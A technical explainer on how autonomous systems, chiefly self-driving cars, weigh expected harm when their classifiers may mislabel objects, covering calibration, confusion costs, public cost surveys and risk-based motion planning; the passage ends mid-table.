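# Minimizing harm when a system can misidentify what it may harm

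## How perception enters a harm-minimizing objective

Harm minimization is a way for automated systems to choose actions. The software predicts how much harm each available action would do, then carries out the one with the least predicted harm. Researchers have worked this out most fully for self-driving cars, but the same structure appears in the moderation of online posts and in AI agents, which are language models that act by running commands and editing files. To predict how bad it would be to hit, remove or delete something, the software must first estimate what it is, and this estimate can be wrong.

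Three invented cases show the problem. At dusk, a car's camera picks up a low dark shape in the lane, which could be a fallen person or a bag of rubbish. Braking hard would avoid the shape but might cause a collision with the car close behind. On a social network, a filter processes the post "Saturday we finish them off". Its author may be threatening a minority or looking forward to a football match, so removing the post could silence a harmless fan, while keeping it could leave a threat online. An AI agent told to free disk space finds a database called "orders_test_old". It looks like a leftover copy, but a running shop may still be recording sales in it, and nobody has made a backup.

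All three systems depend on a classifier, software that sorts its input into categories. A *class* is one of these categories, such as pedestrian, hate speech or production database (a database that a live service depends on). The *class probability* is the probability the classifier gives to each class for one object, such as 90% debris and 10% pedestrian. The *planner* compares possible actions and selects one. It can be very simple. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts as a planner any fixed rule that turns the objects in a scene into an action, from a braking controller to a program that picks among ready-made trajectories.

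### The objective

Let $a$ stand for an action, $i$ for an object the action might affect, and $k$ for a class. The planner picks the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\;P(\text{class }k\text{ for }i)\times P(a\text{ harms }i)\times w_k$$

where "arg min" means the action that makes the sum smallest. The first factor is the class probability. The second is the chance that the action damages the object, which for a car is mostly a matter of distance, speed and braking power. The third, $w_k$, is the *harm weight*: the number the objective uses for how bad it is to harm a member of class $k$. The whole sum is the action's *expected harm*, the probability of each possible outcome times its harm, added up. Only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying all of them by ten multiplies every action's total by ten and leaves the choice where it was.

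A harm weight is a number that someone sets by hand or fits to data. *Moral weight* is how much harm to a being or thing ought to count, whatever number the system uses. The formula doesn't ensure that harm weights reflect moral weights, though a designer may hope they do.

Now take the car and some made-up numbers. The weights are 100 for a pedestrian, 20 for an occupied car and 1 for debris, which might scratch the paint. The classifier gives the shape a 10% probability of being a pedestrian and 90% of being debris, and it is certain about the car behind. If the car continues, it has a 90% chance of hitting the shape and no chance of a rear-end collision. If it brakes hard, the chance of hitting the shape falls to 10%, and the chance of a collision from behind rises to 30%. The shape's expected weight is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, so the totals are:

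- Continue: 0.9 × 10.9 + 0 × 20 = 9.81
- Brake: 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.09

The car brakes, even though the shape is nine times as likely to be rubbish as a person. With these numbers, braking has the lower expected harm whenever the shape's expected weight exceeds 7.5, which means a pedestrian probability above about 6.6%.

That threshold determines which perception errors matter. If the classifier had put the probability of a pedestrian at 40% instead of 10%, its estimate would have been badly wrong, but the car would still have braked. Pham and colleagues use this fact in a method that tests where an unseen object would change the planner's action, then runs high-resolution detection only there and on the detections that support the current action. On three driving datasets, the method produced the same action as full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter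 of the pixels.

The formula is similar to several published ones, but simpler. The most general of these is the rule from Bayesian decision theory in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024), which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities of the classes. The decisions need not match the classes one for one, so a system can have two classes and five actions, one of which may be to abstain. In driving research, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision times the estimated harm from it. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it as expected severity, which a planner can either minimize or hold below a limit. The planner in *RACP* (2024) comes closest to using a weight per class.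 It uses an object's category to scale collision severity between 0 and 1, with 1 for the worst harm, particularly to *vulnerable road users*, people in traffic without a vehicle body around them.

The simple version treats the chance of harm as independent of the class, but a person may get up and walk while a bag stays put, so in practice the class affects both the weight and the forecast of movement. It also takes an average, whereas a designer more worried about rare disasters might prefer a different *risk measure*, such as conditional value at risk, the average harm over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Finally, it adds up harm object by object, so ten objects and five classes require only fifty terms. Some planners use classes differently. In *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), each object's class determines a region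 the robot must stay out of, and the probability of staying safe depends on every combination of classes the objects might have. Ten objects and five classes have nearly ten million combinations, so that planner relies on a special structure in the problem to keep the computation manageable.

The formula fits the other two cases less closely. The filter labels a post, but the harm falls on the post's targets or its author, so the class also determines whom each action could harm. An AI agent may have no explicit probabilities or weights, so for the agent the formula is best read as a description of what a sound decision would take into account.

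### Why use classes at all

A designer could in principle skip the categories and estimate the harm to each individual directly, but time and sensors both limit this. A driving planner repeatedly scores many candidate trajectories, and Geisslinger and colleagues note that the harm estimate must be quick enough to compute while the car is moving. They therefore reduce road users to two kinds, protected (cars, trucks) and unprotected (pedestrians, cyclists), and feed in masses, speeds and angles of impact. As for sensors, a few dozen pixels may be enough to tell a person from a post, but they will not show whether the person has brittle bones. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister, observed that no vehicle then had all the information needed to forecast an accident's consequences reliably.

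Driving legally also requires classification. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, point out that a vehicle may have to yield to other traffic participants but not to wild animals, so it has to tell them apart. They derived 39 categories with distinct legal requirements from the German traffic code. The largest list of detection classes they found in a driving dataset was nuScenes's, with 23, and the legal categories matched the dataset classes only to a limited extent.

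German rules also limit how fine the categories may be. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted systems to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, so a system must at least distinguish people from animals and property. For unavoidable accidents, the commission ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Parliament included a similar ban in the act on autonomous driving that took effect in July 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). Under such rules, a planner that estimated each person's frailty and steered accordingly in an unavoidable crash would be illegal even if its estimates were perfect.

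Driving systems have so far kept object classes, even as they move to large neural networks trained from sensor input to steering. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned numerical representations between its parts but also keeps explicit objects and their semantic attributes.

### Four errors, and the one that accuracy repairs

The example assumed every number was right. Each row below changes one thing. The car should brake in every row, but it continues if the expected weight is under 7.5.

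| What goes wrong | What the planner works with | Expected weight of the shape | Continue | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pedestrian 10%, debris 90% | 10.9 | 9.81 | 7.09 |
| Wrong label | "debris", taken as certain | 1 | 0.90 | 6.10 |
| Wrong probability | pedestrian 2%, debris 98% | 2.98 | 2.68 | 6.30 |
| Wrong weight | "pedestrian", certain, with weight 5 | 5 | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| Missing class | pedestrian 5%, debris 95%; in truth a scooter rider | 5.95 | 5.36 | 6.60 |

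In the wrong-label row, the shape is a person, but the planner receives only the label "debris". *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) explains that reducing the probabilities to the single most probable class is standard practice. This treats all mistakes as equally bad unless the designer adds *confusion costs*, which are penalties for treating an object of one class as if it belonged to another. A *miss* is a failure to recognize a member of a class, and a *false alarm* is the assignment of that class to something outside it. Missing a pedestrian can kill them, while a false alarm causes needless emergency braking. *EMPERROR* (2024), which stress-tests driving planners with plausible perception errors, describes a common design in which a detector passes the planner a set of boxes, one per object. If the detector misses an object entirely, that object has no box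 and therefore no term in the sum, whatever its weight would have been.

Better accuracy, meaning a larger share of objects labeled correctly, fixes this error. With a sharper camera, the car labels the object "pedestrian", the expected weight rises to 100, and braking becomes the less harmful option, at 16 against 90.

A classifier can label images as accurately as possible and still give the wrong probability. Suppose a hundred shapes look exactly like this one on camera and ten of them are people. The most accurate way to label those images is to call them all debris, which is right ninety times. A classifier that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 2% gives the same labels as one that puts it at 10%, so the two are equally accurate, but the car brakes only with the second. They differ in *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration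 through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time.

They also show why a planner needs calibration. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. The best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the true chance of rain is at least 10%, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply the same cutoff to it. If the forecast isn't calibrated, that cutoff is no longer guaranteed to be the best one. The car's 6.6% threshold works the same way.

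*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) calls calibration and accuracy "essentially orthogonal", because a classifier can reach the highest possible accuracy with arbitrarily bad calibration, for instance by always giving the likeliest class a probability of 100%. Even if a classifier correctly labels every rubbish bag as debris, the car will brake hard for every bag if the classifier always gives pedestrian a 10% probability. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated, and tests dozens of methods for correcting a finished classifier's probabilities against held-out data. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a classifier that gave every shape on the road the average probability of being a pedestrian would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people from bags.

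A system can perceive correctly and still use the wrong weight. The classifier may recognize a pedestrian with certainty while the table holds a 5 where the designer meant 100, and no improvement to the camera or the network would correct that number. Errors this large are probably rare, but weights skewed by their data are easier to imagine. Geisslinger and colleagues, who fitted their harm estimates to American crash records, made the impact areas symmetrical to reduce a bias against front-seat passengers. A weight can also match the designer's intention exactly and still differ greatly from moral weight. Ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal either problem, because they ignore how severe a confusion is. In an example from Mori and colleagues, mistaking a child for a dog may be much worse than the reverse, but the usual scores count the two errors equally.

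In the last row, a person on an electric scooter is lying across the lane, and the classifier can choose only among pedestrians, cars and debris. Its probabilities must add up to one over that list, so it assigns the rider to whatever the image most resembles. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows existing detectors labelling a giraffe as a cow, a sheep, a dog or a horse. Sometimes this kind of error does no damage. If the classifier had chosen "pedestrian", the label would have been slightly wrong, but the car would have braked. Test accuracy doesn't reveal these errors, because a test set built from the same list contains no scooter riders.

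The usual remedy is to let the classifier label an object "unknown". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this the open-set assumption, under which some classes are missing from the training data and the model ideally recognizes their members as unknown. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025), in *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, compared such detectors and found that some with better scores on the known classes found substantially fewer of the unknown objects. They also argue that one catch-all label is too crude, since a car should wait for an unknown animal but steer around unknown debris. The objective has the same difficulty because it needs one harm weight for "unknown". In the example, any weight above 7.5 makes the car brake hard for every unfamiliar object that the classifier flags with certainty.

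Since the planner uses only the product of these factors, an error in one can also hide an error in another. Suppose the car drives at people because the classifier puts the probability of a pedestrian at 2%. A designer who sees this could raise the pedestrian weight from 100 to 400, which brings the expected weight to 8.98 and makes the car brake. But where the classifier correctly gives 3%, the change raises the expected weight from 3.97, at which the car rightly continues, to 12.97, at which it makes a needless emergency stop.

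## Choosing a label when some mistakes are worse

A designer can make a car more careful around people by changing how it labels objects, without changing the harm weights. When a planner accepts only one class per object, the usual rule is to choose the most probable class, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. A rule that sets a penalty for each kind of mistake can treat some as worse than others.

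### What the usual rule assumes

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that an object's true class is $y$, and let $c(k,y)$ be the confusion cost of labeling it $k$ when it is really $y$. A correct label costs nothing. The expected cost of choosing label $k$ is then

$$\sum_{y} c(k,y)\,p(y)$$

Now suppose every mistake costs 1. The sum is then the total probability of all the classes other than $k$, which is $1-p(k)$, and it is smallest for the label with the largest $p(k)$. So picking the most probable class amounts to minimizing expected cost with equal costs for all mistakes. Chan and colleagues call this the "robotistic" attitude. They point out that the German, European and international recommendations on the ethics of automated driving never mention the problem explicitly.

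The general rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost, whatever the costs are. In their example, a classifier gives part of an image a 60% probability of being street and 40% of being a dog. Taking a dog for street costs 2, and taking street for a dog costs 1. The expected costs are:

- "Street": 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
- "Dog": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The rule picks "dog", although street is more probable. As with harm weights, only the ratio of the costs matters.

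Developers can apply this rule to a finished classifier. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) takes this approach because most people now start from pre-trained models, and the penalty for each kind of mistake may not be known during training. If the penalties change, developers can update the labels without retraining the classifier.

### The two-class threshold

With two classes, the rule reduces to a single cutoff. Let $p$ be the probability that a shape is a pedestrian, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm. The label "not a pedestrian" has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and "pedestrian" has $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. "Pedestrian" is the cheaper label when

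$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In the dog example, the threshold is 1/3, and the dog's 40% is above it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%.

The same formula gives the 6.6% threshold at which the car in the earlier example starts to brake. If the shape is debris, braking does 5.2 units more harm than continuing (6.1 against 0.9). If it is a person, continuing does 74 units more harm than braking (90 against 16). The threshold is therefore 5.2 / (5.2 + 74), or 6.6%. A pedestrian's harm weight was 100 times that of debris, but mistaking a person for debris adds only about 14 times as much harm as the reverse mistake, because braking has risks of its own and doesn't always save the person. A designer who copied the harm weights into a table of harms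 for each mistake would get a threshold of 1% instead.

A threshold this low depends on good calibration, which a change in base rates can spoil. Suppose a classifier learned from roads where one shape in a thousand was a person, and the car now drives where one in a hundred is. If people and bags each look as they did before, an output of 0.2% now corresponds to a true probability of about 2%, which is above a 1% cutoff. The same problem arises when a medical classifier is used on a different group of patients. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that standard scores for probabilities, such as the Brier score, do not easily extend to cases where some errors are worse than others. It develops a way to weight performance by how bad each kind of error is and average it over a range of base rates.

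Some systems can also ask a person to decide. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds a fixed review cost to the costs of misses and false alarms. If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 1 and a review by an infallible expert 0.5, then review has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability that the case is positive is between 0.5% and 50%. If reviewers make mistakes, review costs more and that range narrows. Review also takes time, which a platform deciding whether to remove a post often has and a car about to hit something does not.

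The formula doesn't determine the costs, and often an engineer makes them up. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 when a robot strays more than 3 meters from its path, 5 when it comes within 0.8 meters of an obstacle and 25 when it collides, and describes the ratio as "reasonable engineering judgement". The paper also tests other ratios, which is about as much as a developer can do without outside evidence on how bad each failure is.

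### Asking the public for the costs

Chan and colleagues tried to get the costs from the public. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people submitted 5,045 cost proposals through an online survey. The survey used images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 European cities that researchers commonly use to train driving software. Each image had one object marked in red, and participants rated how bad it would be for the system to mistake that object for something in each of the other five categories. The six categories were drivable, non-drivable, static, info, human and dynamic.

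Participants used sliders to rate how bad each mistake was. The lowest setting, 1, meant the mistake was as bad as taking a car for a bus. Each of the six higher settings was ten times worse than the one before, up to a million for a fatal mistake. The software randomly assigned each participant to judge as a passenger of the self-driving car or as someone outside it.

Outsiders rated the worst mistake, taking a person for drivable road, about six times as severe as passengers did. Women rated it about eleven times as severe as men did. To test whether these differences could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels a million times. Only 0.52% of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the one between passengers and outsiders, and none matched the difference between women and men. However, they shuffled answers rather than people, and the average participant gave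 about ten answers, so the test probably overstates the certainty. All the groups' ratings were much closer to each other than to rating all mistakes as equally severe.

The researchers then put each group's average costs into the decision rule of an existing network that labels every pixel of an image. They counted a person as overlooked if the network labeled less than half of that person's pixels as human. They looked at two zones in front of the car, extending to its braking distances at 50 km/h and 30 km/h, which they took as 46.5 and 20.6 meters.

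| Source of the costs | Cost of taking a person for road (car for bus = 1) | People overlooked within 46.5 m | People overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | about 55,000 | 534 (13.5%) | 77 (9.4%) |
| Outsiders | about 320,000 | 607 (15.4%) | 82 (10.0%) |
| Men | about 40,000 | 550 (13.9%) | 79 (9.7%) |
| Women | about 450,000 | 599 (15.2%) | 81 (9.9%) |
| Equal costs | same as any mistake | 745 (18.9%) | 90 (11.0%) |

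The network would have overlooked fewer people with any of the survey's penalty tables than it did with equal penalties for all mistakes. But it overlooked more people with the penalties chosen by the groups that penalized missing a person most heavily than with those chosen by the other groups. Outsiders' penalties led to 73 more overlooked people than passengers' penalties in the larger zone, and women's led to 49 more than men's.

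This happens because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the weights given to the two mistakes, and outsiders and women also gave more weight to the opposite mistake, taking something else for a person. To use invented numbers, weights of 400,000 for a miss and 4,000 for a false alarm give a threshold of 1%, while weights of 50,000 and 250 give 0.5%. The second pair makes the system more sensitive to people, although it gives a miss only one-eighth of the weight. Moving every slider up to make the car more careful would have had no effect. Chan and colleagues think participants probably did not foresee this, and suggest that future surveys show people the consequences of their answers, such as a map of who would be overlooked.

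The survey had other weaknesses. On average, participants rated it "challenging", and some complained about the unfamiliar scale. Those who were supposed to judge from outside the car still saw the scene from inside it, with only a written instruction to imagine otherwise. All participants were volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The researchers say they neither recommend nor advise against using the survey's costs in cars. They tested only perception from a single camera, whereas real vehicles combine several sensors. They also doubt that public opinion can settle what the costs should be, since following the majority may systematically disadvantage vulnerable minorities. Still, they regard equal costs as a moral choice too, though one nobody made deliberately. They think the German ethics commission's rule on accepting damage to animals or property to spare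 people may be a reason for strongly unequal costs. The designer would then have to balance those costs against the need for a car that doesn't brake too often to be usable.

The paper's comments from the car industry are more favorable. They describe the survey method as a possible part of the design process, because it finds more pedestrians at "almost the same" rate of false positives. That description is generous, since with the passengers' costs, the share of pixels labeled "human" that were not human rose by about a quarter, from 11.8% to 15.0%. The comments also list work that remains before industry could use the method. Safety depends on the whole vehicle, and a planner can sometimes compensate for an error in perception, so developers would have to account for the planner when they set the costs. The survey's tasks would also have to be clearer. Researchers could also compare the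 system with what people actually see, instead of asking what they expect it to see.

### Does distance in a taxonomy track harm?

An earlier paper, *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018), ranked traffic mistakes by severity without asking anyone. Its table gives four plus signs to taking a pedestrian for background, three to taking a vehicle for background, two to taking a pedestrian for a vehicle, and one to every other confusion among these classes. This ordering is sensible, but setting a threshold requires numbers. If a mistake with four plus signs is 4 times as bad as a mistake with one, a system choosing between pedestrian and background should label the object a pedestrian when the probability that it is one exceeds 20%. If the mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.1%.

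A table like this also grows quickly. Six categories have 30 possible confusions, and a thousand have nearly a million, too many for anyone to rate by hand. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) instead used a tree of categories from WordNet, a database of English words in which, for example, dogs come under animals. They measured the severity of a mistake by the height in the tree of the lowest category that contains both the true class and the predicted one. Well-known image classifiers had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but by this measure the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before. The researchers attributed this partly to training methods that treat all wrong answers alike, and proposed two methods that penalize severe mistakes more.

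The distances can also serve as confusion costs in the expected-cost rule. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, tested this with several training methods and found that it almost always made the remaining mistakes less severe and barely changed their number. They measured severity by distance in the tree, so the mistakes did not necessarily become less harmful.

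There is good reason to doubt that distance in WordNet's hierarchy reflects how harmful a mistake is. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a car identifying something at the roadside, where mistaking a person for a tree is worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. WordNet's hierarchy ranks the lamppost mistake as worse, because people and trees are both organisms while a lamppost is an artifact.

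Mori and colleagues identify a more basic problem. Distance in a tree is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that mistaking a child for a dog is worse than mistaking a dog for a child. Even in their own hierarchy of legal and safety categories, distance reflects severity only "to a limited degree". A larger distance between two legal categories means that the car would break more rules, but how bad this is depends on which rules. They found only two confusions between legal categories that would merely make the car more cautious. Most of the others led directly to a breach of traffic law, so Mori and colleagues treated these as critical and concluded that training methods based on hierarchies may not be necessary.

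A taxonomy is useful to a designer when classes close together in the tree call for similar actions, as a car and a truck do, but it helps little when a system confuses people with things.

### When the cost depends on the scene

Even if its numbers are right, a fixed table is also limited because it assigns the same penalty to missing a pedestrian five meters ahead and missing one behind a fence across the street. Recent work on detection mostly tries to correct this, though so far for scoring detectors rather than for choosing labels.

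*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) scores a detector using each object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this metric. It weights each object by its criticality, meaning how necessary it is to perceive the object to avoid danger, times the severity of a possible collision. The most heavily weighted miss counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, so that many easy detections can't hide it.

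In one of the simulated scenes, the detector misses a single car approaching an intersection from the left, on course for a collision. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds nearly everything else. The scenes came from a dataset of accidents, and the detector was a statistical model with adjustable errors. The example therefore shows that the two scores can diverge, but not how often they do on real roads.

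*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the object's class and measures errors by braking. It scores a missed object by the hardest braking that avoiding it would have required at any moment, and a phantom object by the total speed a car would lose by braking for it. In one recording, a phantom stayed about 20 to 25 meters ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Braking for it would never have been more than gentle, but the lost speed would have added up to 26 km/h.

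Counting errors can rank detectors in the wrong order. On one dataset, a detector with 40,172 phantom cars caused about a third less unnecessary braking than one with 36,239, whose phantoms lasted longer. Between 65% and 93% of errors, depending on the detector and dataset, fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. Their metric can also overrate errors because it ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the path of the car using the detector, so the researchers recommend the metric for finding cases worth examining, not for certifying safety.

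Braking effort is also the same whether the system misses a cyclist or a crate in the same position. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) objects that most metrics of this kind deal with encounters between vehicles and neglect how easily pedestrians and cyclists are hurt and how suddenly they can change direction. A full measure of an error's severity would need both the object's class and the scene, which a planner already combines when it calculates expected harm.

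Pham and colleagues' method gets some of this benefit without a table rating how bad each mistake is. It searches more closely wherever an unseen object would change the planner's action, and it found 24% to 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists that the first, coarser detection had missed.

### Counting severity twice

If a planner weights outcomes by harm, the labels it receives should not also be chosen by how harmful each mistake would be. Labels chosen that way have a low threshold for "pedestrian" because hitting a pedestrian is so harmful. If the planner then treats the label as certain and applies the full pedestrian weight, it counts severity twice.

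In the car example, suppose a shape has a 2% probability of being a pedestrian. If the planner receives the probabilities, the shape's expected weight is 2.98, and continuing has an expected harm of 2.68, against 6.30 for braking. Now suppose the planner instead receives a label, chosen by a rule that treats missing a pedestrian as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Since 2% is above the rule's 1% threshold, the label is "pedestrian", and the planner gives the shape a weight of 100. It then calculates an expected harm of 90 for continuing and 16 for braking, so the car brakes hard, even though at a 2% probability braking has more than twice the expected harm of continuing.

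If a car should brake for a 2% chance of a person, then the harm weights are wrong, and the designer ought to raise the pedestrian's weight or lower the one for the car behind. The double count instead gives the same weight of 100 to a shape that is almost certainly a bag and to a person the classifier recognizes with 99% probability. If the car can avoid only one of them, the planner rates them equally, although their expected weights are about 3 and 99, and it could steer the car into the person.

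Developers can also account for severity during training. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving the network a higher penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for background. Suppose the training counts every error on a pedestrian 100 times as heavily as an error on background. A network that fits this objective perfectly will output odds of a pedestrian that are 100 times the true odds, so a shape with a 2% chance of being a person gets an output of 67%. If the developer then applies a 100-to-1 labeling rule to these outputs, the two factors multiply to 10,000, and the system labels a shape a pedestrian whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.01%. This could happen if separate teams set the two ratios, even if each ratio is defensible by itself.

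Gamerdinger and colleagues met a similar problem in designing an evaluation metric. They dropped part of the earlier safety metric because the time taken to detect an object was so strongly correlated with whether a collision occurred that a score should not include both.

To avoid counting severity twice, a designer has to decide where to account for it. If the planner adds up expected harm, it should get calibrated probabilities, with no confusion costs applied and any extra weighting from training undone. If the planner follows a fixed rule for each class, such as stopping for anything labeled "pedestrian", severity belongs in the confusion costs, which should also reflect any harm the stop itself may cause. Some cars need both methods, because traffic law requires them to yield to certain classes while the planner also compares the harm of different paths. They can use the cost-based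 label to decide whether to yield and the calibrated probabilities to calculate harm.

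## Giving objects harm weights in a motion planner

The harm weights so far have been fixed numbers, such as 100 for a pedestrian. But hitting a pedestrian at walking pace may only bruise them, while hitting one at 50 km/h can kill, so a planner for a real car needs a weight that depends on the collision as well as the class. Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that calculates a weight for each possible collision instead of using a fixed weight for each class. Class still has a large influence on the weight, because the calculation depends on what kind of road user the car might hit.

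### From trajectories to risks

The planner repeats four steps throughout the drive. First, it generates many candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and calculates the risk each poses to every road user, including the car's occupants. Second, it sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, based on criteria such as whether the car can physically drive them and whether their risk stays below a limit. Third, it calculates a cost for each candidate in the highest level that contains any. Finally, it follows the lowest-cost candidate for one time step.

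The planner in Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm. To estimate that probability, a neural network predicts a road user's movement from their last two seconds of movement, the traffic nearby and a map. For each tenth of a second ahead, it gives the most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The planner then adds up the probability of all the positions in which the vehicle and the road user would overlap.

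For the harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. If road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ and speeds $v_A$ and $v_B$, and their directions differ by the angle $\alpha$, the planner works out $u$, the speed at which they approach each other, and from it the change in A's speed:

$$u^2=v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha+v_B^2,\qquad \Delta v_A=u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

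The fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. An injury curve then turns the speed change into harm between 0 and 1:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=c_1\Delta v+c_{\text{area}}-c_0$$

Here $H$ is the probability of at least one serious injury, meaning grade three or higher on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for protected and unprotected road users. At the same speed change, $H$ is higher for unprotected road users. The term $c_{\text{area}}$ accounts for where a vehicle is hit.

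For each road user, the planner multiplies the collision probability by the harm at each moment of a trajectory and uses the highest product as the risk to that road user. It doesn't add the products together, because the chances of hitting the same person now and a tenth of a second later are not independent.

### A pedestrian with the mass of a car

An object's class therefore affects the harm estimate through the choice of injury curve and, possibly, through the mass. Suppose a 1,500 kg car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. A collision would change the pedestrian's speed by 10 × 1,500/1,575, or about 9.5 m/s. If the planner mistakes the pedestrian for another 1,500 kg car, it calculates a change of 10 × 1,500/3,000, or 5 m/s, and then applies the injury curve for people inside a vehicle.

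This example assumes that the planner looks up a typical mass for each class. The dissertation refers readers to a separate student thesis for its method of estimating mass. A planner that estimated mass from an object's measured size might get the pedestrian's mass roughly right, but would still use the wrong curve if it chose the curve by class.

An example with invented coefficients shows how the two errors combine. Let $c_1$ be 0.2 for both curves, $c_0$ be 3 for unprotected road users and 5 for protected ones, and $c_{\text{area}}$ be zero.

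| What the planner assumes about the pedestrian | Speed change | Injury curve | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 kg, unprotected (correct) | 9.5 m/s | unprotected | 0.25 |
| 1,500 kg, unprotected | 5 m/s | unprotected | 0.12 |
| 75 kg, protected | 9.5 m/s | protected | 0.04 |
| 1,500 kg, protected (a car) | 5 m/s | protected | 0.02 |

With these numbers, the misclassification reduces the estimated harm to about a fourteenth of the correct value, even though the classifier has recognized a road user and the collision probability may be accurate.

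The same mistake makes the planner overestimate the danger to its own occupants. Hitting the pedestrian would change the car's speed by 0.5 m/s, but the planner calculates 5 m/s. Other mistakes make it underestimate that danger. If the car hit a stationary 15,000 kg truck at 10 m/s, the car's speed would change by about 9.1 m/s, but a planner that mistook the truck for a car would again calculate 5 m/s. Both vehicles count as protected, so this error comes entirely from the wrong mass.

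The harm estimate covers only injuries to people, so it presumably counts no harm to an object that the classifier labels as debris. The planner would then avoid a person mislabeled as debris only as an obstacle or to protect the people in the car.

### A limit on risk

The limit in the second step is called the maximum acceptable risk. If at least one candidate stays within it, the planner may not choose one that exceeds it, however much time that would save. If none does, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk until an acceptable trajectory is available again.

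Geisslinger demonstrates this with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the planner also penalizes driving below its target speed. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even without a rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. Two seconds was enough in the example, but further experiments showed that a horizon of about one second can be too short to reveal the risk before the car begins the maneuver.

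If the planner misclassifies an object, it can accept a trajectory whose risk is over the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a candidate trajectory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the pedestrian from the example. With the correct harm of 0.25, the risk is 2.5 in 100,000, so the planner rules the candidate out if a safer one exists. With the harm for a car, the risk is about 0.2 in 100,000, so the planner treats the candidate as acceptable and can weigh its risk against the time it saves.

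### Dividing the risk

Several trajectories usually pass the limit, and they may endanger different people. A car between a truck and a cyclist can move towards the truck, which increases the risk to its own occupants, or towards the cyclist. To choose a trajectory, Geisslinger and colleagues combine three principles and then adjust the result for responsibility.

The first, which they call the Bayes principle, minimizes $J_B$, the average risk over all $n$ road users. For a given $n$, this is the same as minimizing the total risk. The equality principle minimizes $J_E$, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The maximin principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, minimizes $J_M$, which depends on the greatest harm anyone might suffer, regardless of its probability. The planner raises this harm to a power to shrink it to about the size of the other terms.

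The dissertation uses three invented choices between two options to argue that none of these principles is enough by itself.

| Option A | Option B | Average risk | Equality | Greatest harm |
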